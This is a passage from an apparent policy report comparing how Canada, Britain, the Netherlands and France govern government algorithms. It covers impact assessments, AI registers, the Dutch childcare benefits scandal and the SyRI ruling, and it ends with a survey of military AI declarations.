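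At every level, departments must test for bias, monitor results, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision. At higher levels, they must also give anyone refused a benefit or service an explanation of that person's case.

### A benefits model at Level I

One published assessment covers a machine-learning model for employment insurance. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit, but the amount often stays the same. The model identifies cases where a recalculation would not change the amount, so that officers can work on the others.

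The Government of Canada published a score of 30 for the model, which put it at Level I. The questionnaire has changed over the years, but a score of 30 would still be Level I on the current scale, where it is 18% of the maximum. If the department had already taken the 15% deduction, the original score would have been about 35 points, or 21%, which is also Level I.

At Level I, the department did not need an expert review, special training or senior approval, and it did not have to tell claimants about the model. But it planned random spot checks in which staff would recheck cases the model had handled.

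The rating is defensible because a mistake leaves an existing payment in place instead of cutting someone off. But a claimant whose benefit should have gone up would lose money and might never find out. The right to challenge a decision does little to help someone who does not know a model has set the case aside, so claimants depend on the spot checks. Figures on how many errors the checks found, and what the department did about them, would be better evidence of protection than the score.

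### How many assessments exist

*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article in The Conversation, found only 18 published assessments. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a World Privacy Forum report, put the number at 22 by August 2024. Nearly half came from the immigration department. Departments have since published others, including one from August 2025 for facial recognition in the passport programme, which is listed on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*.

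These totals look very small compared with the government's own list of AI systems. The government released its first AI register on 28 November 2025, and the minister responsible called it an important step in building public trust (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. They found few completed assessments among the listed systems and concluded that practice was falling short of the directive.

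They also cite an earlier count, based on a register compiled by university researchers, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a public assessment. This figure does not measure non-compliance, because such a register can include tools that are not subject to the directive.

The directive's exemptions account for some of the gap:

- It covers about 97 federal institutions. The tax agency, which uses AI to detect fraudulent transactions, is outside it by law, as are the armed forces.
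- Systems that departments built or bought before April 2020 are exempt until someone changes them significantly.
- National security systems are exempt, though the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.
- Research, tests that affect no real clients, and tools such as spam filters or translation software are also outside it.

Only 39% of the registered systems, about 160, were in production. The 22 assessments would be enough if one in seven of these made or supported decisions about people. Most systems that make decisions about individuals must use personal information, and about 88 registered systems do. If 39% of those are in production, around 34 are running, and some of them would be exempt. By this rough estimate, the number of missing assessments may be closer to a dozen than to several hundred.

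That estimate could easily be too low. A quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses, and some of the published assessments cover systems that no longer run. The assessment count is also more than a year older than the register. To settle the matter, the government would have to state for each system whether the directive applies and, if not, which exemption covers it.

The border agency's Fuzzy Search shows why this information matters. The tool flags high-risk travellers and goods by comparing names across databases, and it draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The government's guide gives "fuzzy matching" for an officer as an example of what the directive covers. The tool may be exempt because of its age or for security reasons, but a reader of the register can't tell. Das and colleagues point out that the entry includes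 almost nothing about how officers use the flags.

### An unfinished register

According to the OECD, officials compiled Canada's first register from existing impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, then sent the results to departments to check. Outside pressure had therefore already made some of the information public. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023) records one parliamentary question asking the department for its assessments and AI contracts, and whether anyone had broken the directive.

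This method tends to miss systems that nobody has asked about, and the register's definition of AI excludes others. Chinook, the immigration department's tool for processing visa applications, is not listed under that name despite years of complaints from lawyers and applicants. The department maintains that Chinook contains no AI. But the directive also covers tools that use simple rules, so a system missing from the register can still require an assessment.

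The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* commits it to publishing how models were trained and what departments do about quality, bias and privacy, but the first version of the AI register has no columns for most of this. It lists each system's purpose, users, data sources and supplier, and many descriptions emphasise the time staff will save without mentioning errors. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa recommends linking each entry to its impact assessment, which would also make missing assessments easy to see. A second version is due by the end of 2026, and in June officials reported that it was on schedule.

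The Secretariat also acknowledged that it needed better checks on compliance, having relied largely on departments to come forward with their assessments. In a 2024 review, it proposed that before a system launches, a senior official in the department sign a statement that it meets the directive, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary of these statements. It also proposed to end the exemption for bodies such as the Auditor General's office, to ban certain uses, including social scoring, and to drop the duty to release government-owned source code, on the grounds that no other federal rule required that release.

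The questionnaire's current instructions require departments to approve each assessment as well as review it, so at least part of the package has become policy. A senior official who has signed a statement will find it harder to claim ignorance later, but that official also runs the programme and has an interest in launching it on time.

### Britain's transparency records

The British government began with disclosure, publishing the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies could use this template to describe their algorithmic tools. Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer section on details such as the supplier, the data, the role of staff, the risks and how people can appeal.

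Six bodies published records during the voluntary pilot, including the Food Standards Agency and a police force developing a tool to assess the risk of domestic abuse. In February 2024 the government announced that the standard would become mandatory for central departments. The duty applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly. Departments can withhold information on grounds similar to those in freedom-of-information law, such as national security.

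| Date | Published records | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 6 | End of the voluntary pilot |
| November 2024 | 9 | Nine months after the government made the standard mandatory |
| December 2024 | 23 | Three weeks after critical press coverage |
| January 2025 | 33 | Figure used by the Public Accounts Committee |
| June–July 2026 | 133 | International comparison of registers |

For most of 2024 the new duty had almost no visible effect. The *Guardian* reported that November that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the announcement. Departments had tools to register, since 32 of the 87 government bodies surveyed in autumn 2023 by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, were already using AI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, conceded that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough. Within weeks the government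 published 14 records and a policy specifying which bodies and tools the duty covered.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether departments spend money well, criticised the total of 33 in its March 2025 report *Use of AI in Government*. It warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. It also found that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled.

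Departments were short of staff, but that can't explain why they published 14 records in December and none in the spring. They had either drafted the records already or could write them quickly once ministers cared. Similarly, US agencies published overdue inventories after Stanford researchers exposed the gaps. In the roughly 18 months after January 2025, British bodies added about 100 records, or between five and six a month. Because this continued long after the headlines, the publicity seems to have helped make a neglected duty routine, though departments were also adopting more AI.

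### Below central government

The mandatory standard does not bind local councils, which deliver most public services in England, including social care and support for disabled children. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 officials, practitioners and specialists between June and August 2025 about how national principles affect councils' work, concentrating on services for children with special educational needs.

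Interviewees described staff who secretly used ChatGPT and pasted confidential case notes into it, although national guidance forbids putting personal data into public tools. One reported well over a thousand users a month on council networks. Another said their organisation's responsible AI policy was full of jargon and "buried somewhere". A consultant doubted that having a policy changed how people used the tools.

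In one near miss, a social worker asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and it produced something quite different. She noticed because she read the summary; otherwise, the client might have received the wrong care plan. A transparency record would probably not have prevented such a mistake, because it describes a tool that an organisation has knowingly adopted and includes little about how carefully employees read the tool's output.

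Lyu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a lack of capacity. Digital and data specialists make up 2% of the local government workforce, compared with 6% across the public sector, and one interviewee said that best practice was only for councils "with a certain amount of capacity". Data protection law already requires councils to assess risky uses of personal data, but some have far more legal and technical help than others. The 17 interviewees were recruited partly through professional networks, so their accounts can't show how common these problems are. But they suggest that extending the recording duty to councils would increase paperwork more than it would protect people, unless councils also received staff and training.

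### Contracts with suppliers

Canada has written its principles into purchasing rules more firmly than Britain has. When a department uses proprietary software to make or support decisions, the directive requires it to obtain every released version and to keep the right to test the system for an audit, investigation or court case. The department must also be able to let outside experts examine the system, so it should not give the contract to a vendor that refuses these terms.

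The requirement works better for software that a department installs on its own machines than for a model that runs on the supplier's servers and changes every few months. Suppliers developed 38% of the systems in Canada's register, and Microsoft alone accounts for 46 of the 409. The register names the vendors but has no column for audit rights, so it does not show whether departments obtained these terms or ever used them.

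British buyers have relied more on guidance. In March 2024 the Cabinet Office suggested questions that departments could ask bidders about their use of AI, and the Local Government Association, which represents councils, offers a checklist to use before buying. But councils have little bargaining power. People interviewed by Lyu and colleagues described a small group of specialist suppliers that add their own AI to existing products and charge extra for it. One interviewee said that councils were "at the mercy of vendors" when they wanted changes. Microsoft has won public-sector contracts worth more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as the next-largest supplier, Palantir. If a supplier refuses to share its test results, a council that already runs on its software will find it hard to switch to another supplier.

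### What registers around the world leave blank

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, September 2026) is the broadest study of algorithm registers so far. It draws on 8,368 records from 17 national registers and international databases covering 72 countries. The United States supplied 3,611 of the records and the Netherlands 1,507, together about 61% of the sample. The same system can appear more than once.

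Das and Guha sorted the registers' columns into 23 kinds of information. They then distinguished information that was missing because the register had no field for it from information that was missing because the agency left the field blank.

Registers mostly ask what a system is. All of them record its name and the organisation responsible, and nearly all record the type of technology. Few ask what someone harmed by the system would want to know:

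| Information | Registers that ask for it |
|---|---|
| How to appeal | United States |
| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| External evaluation | France, United States |

This table probably understates what Britain's records cover, since the full template has sections on risks and appeals. Das and Guha may have used the searchable summary data, which omits much of the longer record.

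Agencies often filled in the fields that registers included. Das and Guha looked at every field in each register, 187 in all, and found that 62% were filled in for every record and 13% for fewer than half. Average completion was lowest in the United States, at 55%, and reached 100% in Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore. British records were also almost complete.

A completion rate is misleading on its own because a short form is easier to finish. Argentina's register has fields for five of the 23 kinds of information, and the American register has fields for 21. The average American record is 55% complete, so it contains between 11 and 12 kinds, more than twice as many as a fully completed Argentine record. But a count of filled fields can also mislead, because the American blanks are often in the fields that matter most, such as the appeal process.

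Britain's register can also omit systems even when the records it holds are complete. The European database Public Sector Tech Watch lists 135 uses of AI by British public bodies, about as many as the British register, but Das and Guha could match only six systems between the two. They may have missed some matches because the sources use different names, and the European list includes many pilots. Even so, anyone relying on the official register alone would miss many uses that others have found.

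The comparison also bears on why governments create registers. If they were copying a global model closely, registers that started at about the same time should resemble each other. For each pair of registers, Das and Guha measured the share of all fields in either one that appeared in both. This averaged 54% for registers that began within two years of each other and 50% for the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce. Governments seem to have borrowed the idea of a register and then designed their own forms. That fits a loose version of the world-polity explanation, in which having something called a register matters more than what it contains, but governments could also have come up with the idea independently because they had the same problem.

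### Whether assessment or disclosure has stopped a system

A department can complete every form without changing its systems, which would be means-ends decoupling. Neither country has a well-documented case in which an impact assessment or a transparency record led a department to abandon a system.

In Canada, a department fills in the assessment questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, but publishes only the second version. If the first version reveals a serious risk, the public sees only the redesigned system, or nothing if the team abandons the project. The assessments may therefore have prevented harm without anyone outside government being able to tell. Publishing both versions and a list of abandoned projects would show whether they had.

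In October 2021 Canada's public health agency released an assessment of the software that read vaccination certificates in ArriveCAN, the app that travellers had to use during the pandemic. The following summer a faulty update to the app wrongly told about 10,000 vaccinated travellers to quarantine. The privacy commissioner later found that the border agency had not done enough to ensure the app's accuracy. Officials had done what the directive required for the component they assessed, but the fault was in another part of the app, so the assessment did not protect travellers from it.

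Published assessments help people who want to challenge the government. Kaye interviewed an immigration lawyer who reads them to work out how algorithms affect his clients' cases. Challenges can still fail in court. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit complained about the use of Chinook. The judge accepted that software had assembled some of the input but upheld the refusal, because an officer had made the decision and the decision was reasonable. The court looked mainly at the officer's decision, although the directive requires the department to assess software that assists an officer.

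Britain's best-known withdrawal of a government algorithm came before the recording standard existed. The Home Office used a tool that graded visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the legal group Foxglove took the Home Office to court, and the department dropped the tool in August 2020 before a judge could rule. The campaigners relied on equality and data protection law, as Serbian campaigners did against facial recognition.

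In a more recent case, disclosure did not lead to withdrawal. The Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. In December 2024 the *Guardian* published an internal analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The analysis found that the model selected people at different rates according to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The tool had no transparency record at the time. The department kept the model, arguing that it was reasonable and proportionate and that a member of staff made the final decision on each payment.

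## The Netherlands: courts, auditors and the childcare benefits scandal

British officials kept their fraud model after a newspaper published evidence that it selected some groups more often than others. Dutch governments have faced much stronger pressure. Since 2020 a court has ended one welfare fraud system, the data protection authority has twice fined the tax authority, and a cabinet has resigned over false accusations of fraud. If courts, journalists and legislators can change how any government uses algorithms, they should be able to do it in the Netherlands.

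The country also ranked first of 138 in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, which scored policies and government activity rather than how well AI systems worked. The Global Center on AI Governance praised its "robust AI governance", and the government publicised the result in *Netherlands Takes First Place in the Global Index on Responsible AI* (Digital Government, 2024). But the national algorithm register dates only from December 2022 and the algorithm supervisor from January 2023, after the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

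### How parents came to owe tens of thousands of euros

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim back most of the cost. The tax authority's Benefits department pays them in advance and checks their claims later. In 2013, after news that Bulgarian gangs had been collecting Dutch benefits, politicians demanded tougher checks, and the department began using a risk model. A family could then fall into debt in four steps:

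1. The model compared each application with past ones that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and gave it a score between 0 and 1.
2. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they were not told why an application had scored highly.
3. The officials could stop the payments and demand contracts, invoices and bank statements.
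4. If the parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the cost, the department reclaimed the benefit for the whole year.

If a couple received €10,000 in benefits and had to pay €1,000 of the childcare bill themselves, but could prove they had paid only €800, they owed the department the full €10,000. The department also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, and refused them a repayment plan they could afford.

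Low income raised an applicant's score. From March 2016 to October 2018 the model also took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also discriminated without using the model. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped the benefits of all its customers, many of whom had a migration background. About 300 families lost their benefits this way after a 2014 investigation of one agency in Eindhoven.

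An opinion article in Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, argues that the scandal was an example of bad governance, not irresponsible AI. That is partly right, because if the department had reclaimed only the unproven €200, a wrong flag would have inconvenienced some families instead of ruining them. But the model directed the checks towards people with low incomes, who were least able to repay, and towards foreigners. A government can do serious harm with a fairly simple model if the penalty for a small mistake is severe.

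### Who exposed the scandal, and what it changed

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the Eindhoven agency, represented parents in court and took their complaints to the national ombudsman. In 2017 the ombudsman found that the department had treated the parents disproportionately harshly and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the department, had reached a similar conclusion in a memo that March. Her superiors did not act on it, and parliament learned of it only in 2020.

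Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept publishing new details, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for documents. The reporters revealed that the tax authority had kept secret blacklists of suspected fraudsters, some of whom were listed on unsubstantiated grounds. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice". Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, but his party again won the most seats in the election that March.

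The Council of State, the highest court for benefits disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had failed parents. The domestic-mobilisation explanation relies on independent courts, but these independent judges upheld the rule for years. Parents got relief only after a lawyer, reporters and legislators had forced attention to the harm to families.

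The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million in 2022 for a blacklist. These fines moved money from one part of the state to another. The compensation budget is nearly €12 billion, more than 1,800 times the two fines combined, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Sandra Palmen, the minister now in charge of compensation, hopes to finish by the end of 2027.

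She may miss that date. The foundation that most victims choose to settle their additional losses completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The newspaper NRC also found, based on seven insiders, that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and gave each €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

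Authorities also took children from some of the affected families into care. In September 2026, *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (EenVandaag, 2026) reported that a promised review of all these cases would not go ahead for the time being. According to the parliamentary questions in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a court in The Hague held the state liable on 25 November for harm to one victim's children. Domestic pressure has therefore forced the government to acknowledge the injustice and pay for it, but has done much less to repair the damage.

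### The SyRI judgment

While the benefits scandal was still emerging, campaigners sued over a different fraud-detection system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication). The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it combined records that several public bodies held about the same people.

Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project. They could supply up to 17 categories of data, including work, housing, taxes and benefits. A processing agency replaced names with codes and linked the files. The software gave points for each risk indicator it found, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged people whose total exceeded a threshold. Analysts at the labour inspectorate checked these results by hand. The minister then issued a "risk report"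 on each person who still seemed worth investigating. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person about it.

The government had run five SyRI projects since parliament gave the system a legal basis in 2014, all in what it regarded as problem districts. It kept the indicators and the model secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

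The claimants included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy groups and an association that protects psychotherapy patients. The Netherlands Trade Union Confederation supported them. Two well-known writers also sued, but The Hague District Court rejected their claims because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data. Secrecy would have made this hard for almost anyone to show. The case went ahead because Dutch law lets organisations sue in the general interest.

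Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with it only in accordance with the law, for a legitimate aim, and as far as is necessary in a democratic society. The court went through these conditions on 5 February 2020:

- **Interference.** Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The court added that a risk report had a significant effect on a person even if no investigation followed.
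- **Legal basis.** The court left open whether the legislation was clear enough, because SyRI failed on other grounds.
- **Aim and need.** The government won this point. The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem, including an undisputed €153 million in social security fraud, and that the state could link data to fight it.
- **Fair balance.** The government lost here. Nobody outside could check the indicators or the model, and people did not know that they had been flagged. No independent body reviewed whether a project needed all the data it combined.

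The government said that SyRI used a simple decision tree and no self-learning software. The judges could not verify this because the government had not disclosed the model. They found a risk that SyRI would link poverty or a migration background to fraud, though they did not find that it had discriminated against anyone. They also could not tell whether the safeguards were sufficient.

The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. It removed the legal basis for SyRI but not the general power of public bodies to share data to combat fraud. The judges also said that risk profiling is not unlawful in itself. The government chose not to appeal, so no higher court has confirmed or limited the reasoning.

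### A binding treaty did the work

The claimants issued their summons in March 2018, 14 months before the OECD adopted its AI Principles, so those principles cannot have prompted the case. They also weren't part of the framework the judges applied, which consists of the European Convention and European Union law. The judges interpreted Article 8 using three data protection principles: transparency, limiting data to a stated purpose, and using no more data than necessary. Most AI ethics texts contain a closely similar transparency principle, but the judges took theirs from law that binds the state.

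The treaty was especially useful because Dutch judges may not strike down an act of parliament for breaching the constitution (Article 120 of the constitution), but must set aside any act that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone (Articles 93 and 94). A voluntary text from the OECD or UNESCO is not such a provision, so the claimants could not have won by relying on one.

The case therefore supports the domestic-mobilisation explanation for treaties, but not for AI ethics pledges. It followed the path Simmons described, in which local groups invoke a treaty in court, although she expected treaties to matter least in stable democracies such as the Netherlands. A commentary from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) recounts that Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, also supported the challenge, warning the court of the threat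 to the poorest people's rights.

The UNESCO Recommendation came later still. The Netherlands was the first European country to complete UNESCO's Readiness Assessment, according to TNO's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025). By then SyRI had ended and the register was running, so the assessment could not have caused either change.

### What the auditors found

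The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) checks the government's spending and performance and reports to parliament. It cited the SyRI ruling as background in its first study of algorithms, *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The auditors needed a standard for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), and because the government had none, they wrote their own in consultation with agencies.

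The auditors' ethics criteria closely follow guidelines on human autonomy, preventing harm, fairness and explanation that a European Commission expert group published in 2019. This is the clearest Dutch example of an ethics text that an official body could use against the government. However, the guidelines came from experts and were not a pledge by the state. The auditors also combined them with data protection law and ordinary requirements for managing computer systems.

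The Netherlands Court of Audit then examined nine algorithms at nine agencies. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not, according to *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The auditors had selected the nine through a risk analysis, so the failure rate does not apply to Dutch government as a whole. Six of the agencies did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police had not checked for bias in the system they used to predict where crime would occur. More than a year after the childcare scandal brought down the cabinet, the Benefits department had weak controls on the system it used to award housing benefit.

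The minister responsible for digital affairs promised immediate action. But the auditors called the reaction of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because it seemed to conflict with her intentions. A minister who accepts criticism on behalf of a government may not be able to make every agency accept it.

In 2024 the auditors asked 70 organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the previous five years. The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), gives these results:

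| What the organisations reported | Systems |
|---|---|
| Total | 433 |
| In use | 120 |
| Current experiments | 167 |
| Ended | 141 |
| Status unknown | 5 |
| Listed in the algorithm register | 22 |
| In use or on trial, with a risk assessment | 132 of 287 |
| In use or on trial, without one | 81 of 287 |
| In use or on trial, organisation did not know | 74 of 287 |

Newspapers reported that agencies had registered only 5% of their systems. This figure is somewhat unfair, because the total includes experiments and abandoned systems, and the rules did not require agencies to register every system. But even if all 22 registered systems were in use, they would make up only 18% of the 120 in use. Some of the missing risk assessments were for early experiments, which several agencies planned to assess only after deciding to adopt them.

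Two other findings are harder to excuse. Agencies rated 30 current systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act but had not assessed about a third of them. They also did not know whether 35% of the systems in use were performing as expected. The auditors did not check the agencies' answers and excluded military and national security systems, so the actual situation could be worse.

Agencies put most of their systems in the lowest risk category. The AI Act attaches strict duties to high-risk systems and almost none to minimal-risk ones, and the Netherlands Court of Audit warned in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) that this gives agencies an incentive to choose a low rating. American agencies have the same incentive under their own rules. According to slides by van Noordt (2024), one Dutch organisation told the auditors that it expected to "have to reclassify some systems" when it examined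 them properly. This suggests that some agencies had guessed their ratings, but it is not evidence of deliberate evasion.

The auditors have continued to test individual systems. In May 2026 they rated the government's export control policy as only moderate, partly because the algorithm that customs officers use to decide what to check needed improvement (Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026)).

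### The register and the supervisor

Amsterdam published an algorithm register in 2020, two years before the national one, according to Computer Weekly. The national register followed the benefits scandal, as DutchNews (2024) noted, and parliament had pressed for it. Government policy was for agencies to list all AI systems with a significant impact by the end of 2025. The 1,507 Dutch records that Das and Guha counted do not establish whether agencies met this deadline, because they cover municipalities and simple rule-based algorithms, not only AI in central government.

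Risk assessment has also remained largely voluntary. The government offers agencies a human rights impact assessment for algorithms, and in 2022 parliament voted for a motion to make these assessments compulsory for systems that evaluate people. After the 2024 audit, a minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that assessing high-risk AI would become compulsory under the AI Act. Dutch officials relied on the Act's deadline, which was August 2026 for new systems, instead of setting their own. The EU has since postponed that deadline to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

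The algorithm supervisor, a department of the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), coordinates the work of other regulators and publishes regular reports on risks. *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), one of these reports, discusses random samples in its chapter on profiling. This safeguard would have been valuable in the benefits department.

Suppose officials check 1,000 people whom a model has flagged and find mistakes in 300 of their claims. If they also check 1,000 people at random and find mistakes in 280, the model is hardly better than chance, and it has exposed a particular group to suspicion for almost no gain. Officials would not discover this without the random sample. A model that learns from its own results would also keep flagging the same kinds of people, because those are the people whose mistakes officials have found.

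The supervisor, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since warned that smaller public bodies are falling behind because they lack the capacity to control the AI they adopt. It urged the new cabinet to invest in the register and in supervision, and called the slow implementation of the AI Act worrying.

The two Dutch intelligence services were also developing and using AI faster than they were putting safeguards in place, according to *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026), a report by CTIVD, the committee that oversees them. A general shortage of money is a less convincing explanation here, because these services are far better funded than a small municipality.

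### Practices that outlived the scandal

The student finance agency, DUO, provides the strongest evidence that the lessons did not spread. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and from 2012 DUO used an algorithm to choose whom to check for false addresses. It gave higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived near their parents. Ethnicity was not one of the criteria, but together they led officials to check students with a migration background far more often.

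DUO kept using the algorithm after the SyRI judgment, the cabinet's resignation and the 2022 audit. It stopped in 2023, after journalists reported that nearly all the accused students who had gone to court had a migration background. The education minister apologised in March 2024, and the government later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. Pressure worked, but journalists had to apply it again to DUO, even though the agency had known about the tax authority's scandal for years.

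Cities used similar systems. Rotterdam gave welfare recipients a fraud risk score, and in 2021 the city's auditors warned that gender and neighbourhood might influence it. According to Compact, a Dutch magazine on IT auditing, the interior minister refused Renske Leijten's request for a national investigation of local algorithms, arguing in part that municipalities were responsible for their own. Rotterdam stopped using its model that year, but the protection of residents in other cities still depended on whether local auditors had examined the algorithms used there.

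Parliament has also restored some of the powers the state had under SyRI. In June 2024 the senate approved a law that lets public bodies and some private ones pool data to fight crime and fraud. Opponents call it "Super SyRI", and the data protection authority had advised the senate to reject it. The law includes safeguards that SyRI lacked, such as committees that advise each partnership on whether its data processing is lawful. The 2020 judgment may therefore have improved the drafting, but it neither required the government to give up large-scale data sharing nor persuaded it to.

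Secrecy also persisted or returned. In 2023 the finance ministry released 14 documents about tax and benefits algorithms only after the investigative radio programme Argos asked for them, according to VATupdate's *Documents on the Use and Operation of the Tax and Customs Administration* (2023).

### The same law in France

France shows how much depends on who can bring a case, and when. Article 8 and EU data protection law bind both France and the Netherlands. Since about 2010, France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has used an algorithm that scores households from 0 to 1, and staff use the scores to decide whose claims to check. The algorithm covers households with about 32 million people, whereas SyRI was used in a handful of neighbourhoods.

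La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the source code of older versions of CNAF's scoring algorithm and published its analysis in 2023. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood raised a household's score. CNAF replied that the algorithm looks for overpayments, most of which are honest mistakes, and that a person carries out every check. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. By then it had been running for about 14 years, compared with six for SyRI under its own legislation.

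The Dutch groups had an easier system to challenge. SyRI had its own section in an act of parliament, and the government had to announce each project in its official gazette, so opponents could challenge the system without seeing the code. The French groups first had to obtain the code to show how the scoring worked. Dutch judges also heard their case while newspapers were covering the benefits scandal heavily. A comparison of two countries cannot show which of these differences mattered most. But France and the Netherlands endorsed the OECD Principles on the same day in 2019 and the UNESCO Recommendation on the same day in 2021, so those pledges cannot explain why SyRI ended so much sooner.

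## Military AI declarations as signals between states

Dutch and French campaigners could challenge welfare algorithms in court, but hardly anyone can do that with military AI. Armed forces keep their systems secret, the people most at risk usually live in another country, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence. If the domestic-mobilisation explanation is right, pledges about military AI will therefore change little. Signalling is more likely to work here than with welfare algorithms, because states watch one another's armed forces closely and want to know whether a rival will let badly tested software choose targets.

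### What states promised

The US Defense Department adopted five AI principles in February 2020, as it prepared to use more AI on the battlefield, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means each system has a well-defined use and the department tests it for that use throughout its life. "Governable" means staff can switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, according to the full wording reprinted in AQMEN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

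These principles became a model for other countries. In February 2023 the United States presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. The revised text has ten measures, including legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, rigorous testing and a way to deactivate systems. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, trace the measure on bias to the department's "equitable" principle and give the department's existing weapons reviews as an example of senior oversight. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the Declaration. The United States was largely asking others to adopt policies it already had, so its own endorsement was not evidence of a change.

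The Netherlands and South Korea lead a separate series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Each of the three summits so far has produced a text.

| Text | Main promises | Support | Notable absences | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principles, 2020 | Five principles for the Defense Department's own AI | One department | – | Published policies, but not test results |
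| Political Declaration, 2023 | Ten measures on oversight, testing and safeguards | 54 states by March 2024 | China, Russia | "Appropriate information" that each state chooses to release |
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | A general appeal for responsible use | More than 50 states, including the US and China | Russia | No required reports or inspections |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More detailed principles, including human control over nuclear weapons use | More than 60 states, including the US | China | No required reports or inspections |
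| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Testing rules in procurement, legal reviews, audit trails, incident reporting | 45 states by July 2026 | US, China | Voluntary information-sharing, and visits "where feasible" |

None of these texts is legally binding, and none allows outside inspection without the state's consent. The Declaration calls for systems that "relevant defense personnel" can audit. Steene and Jenks specify that this excludes anyone outside the state's own defence establishment.

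The A Coruña text is more specific than the earlier ones and has less support. Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, though the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists ten more. The endorsers include Britain, France, Ukraine and Pakistan. Some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, according to a report on bbc.bm (2026), which would make sense if specific promises are harder to evade than vague ones. But RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) also points to a long delay before the summit and to worsening relations between the United States and Europe, partly over Greenland. Either could have reduced support even if the wording had stayed the same as in the previous text.

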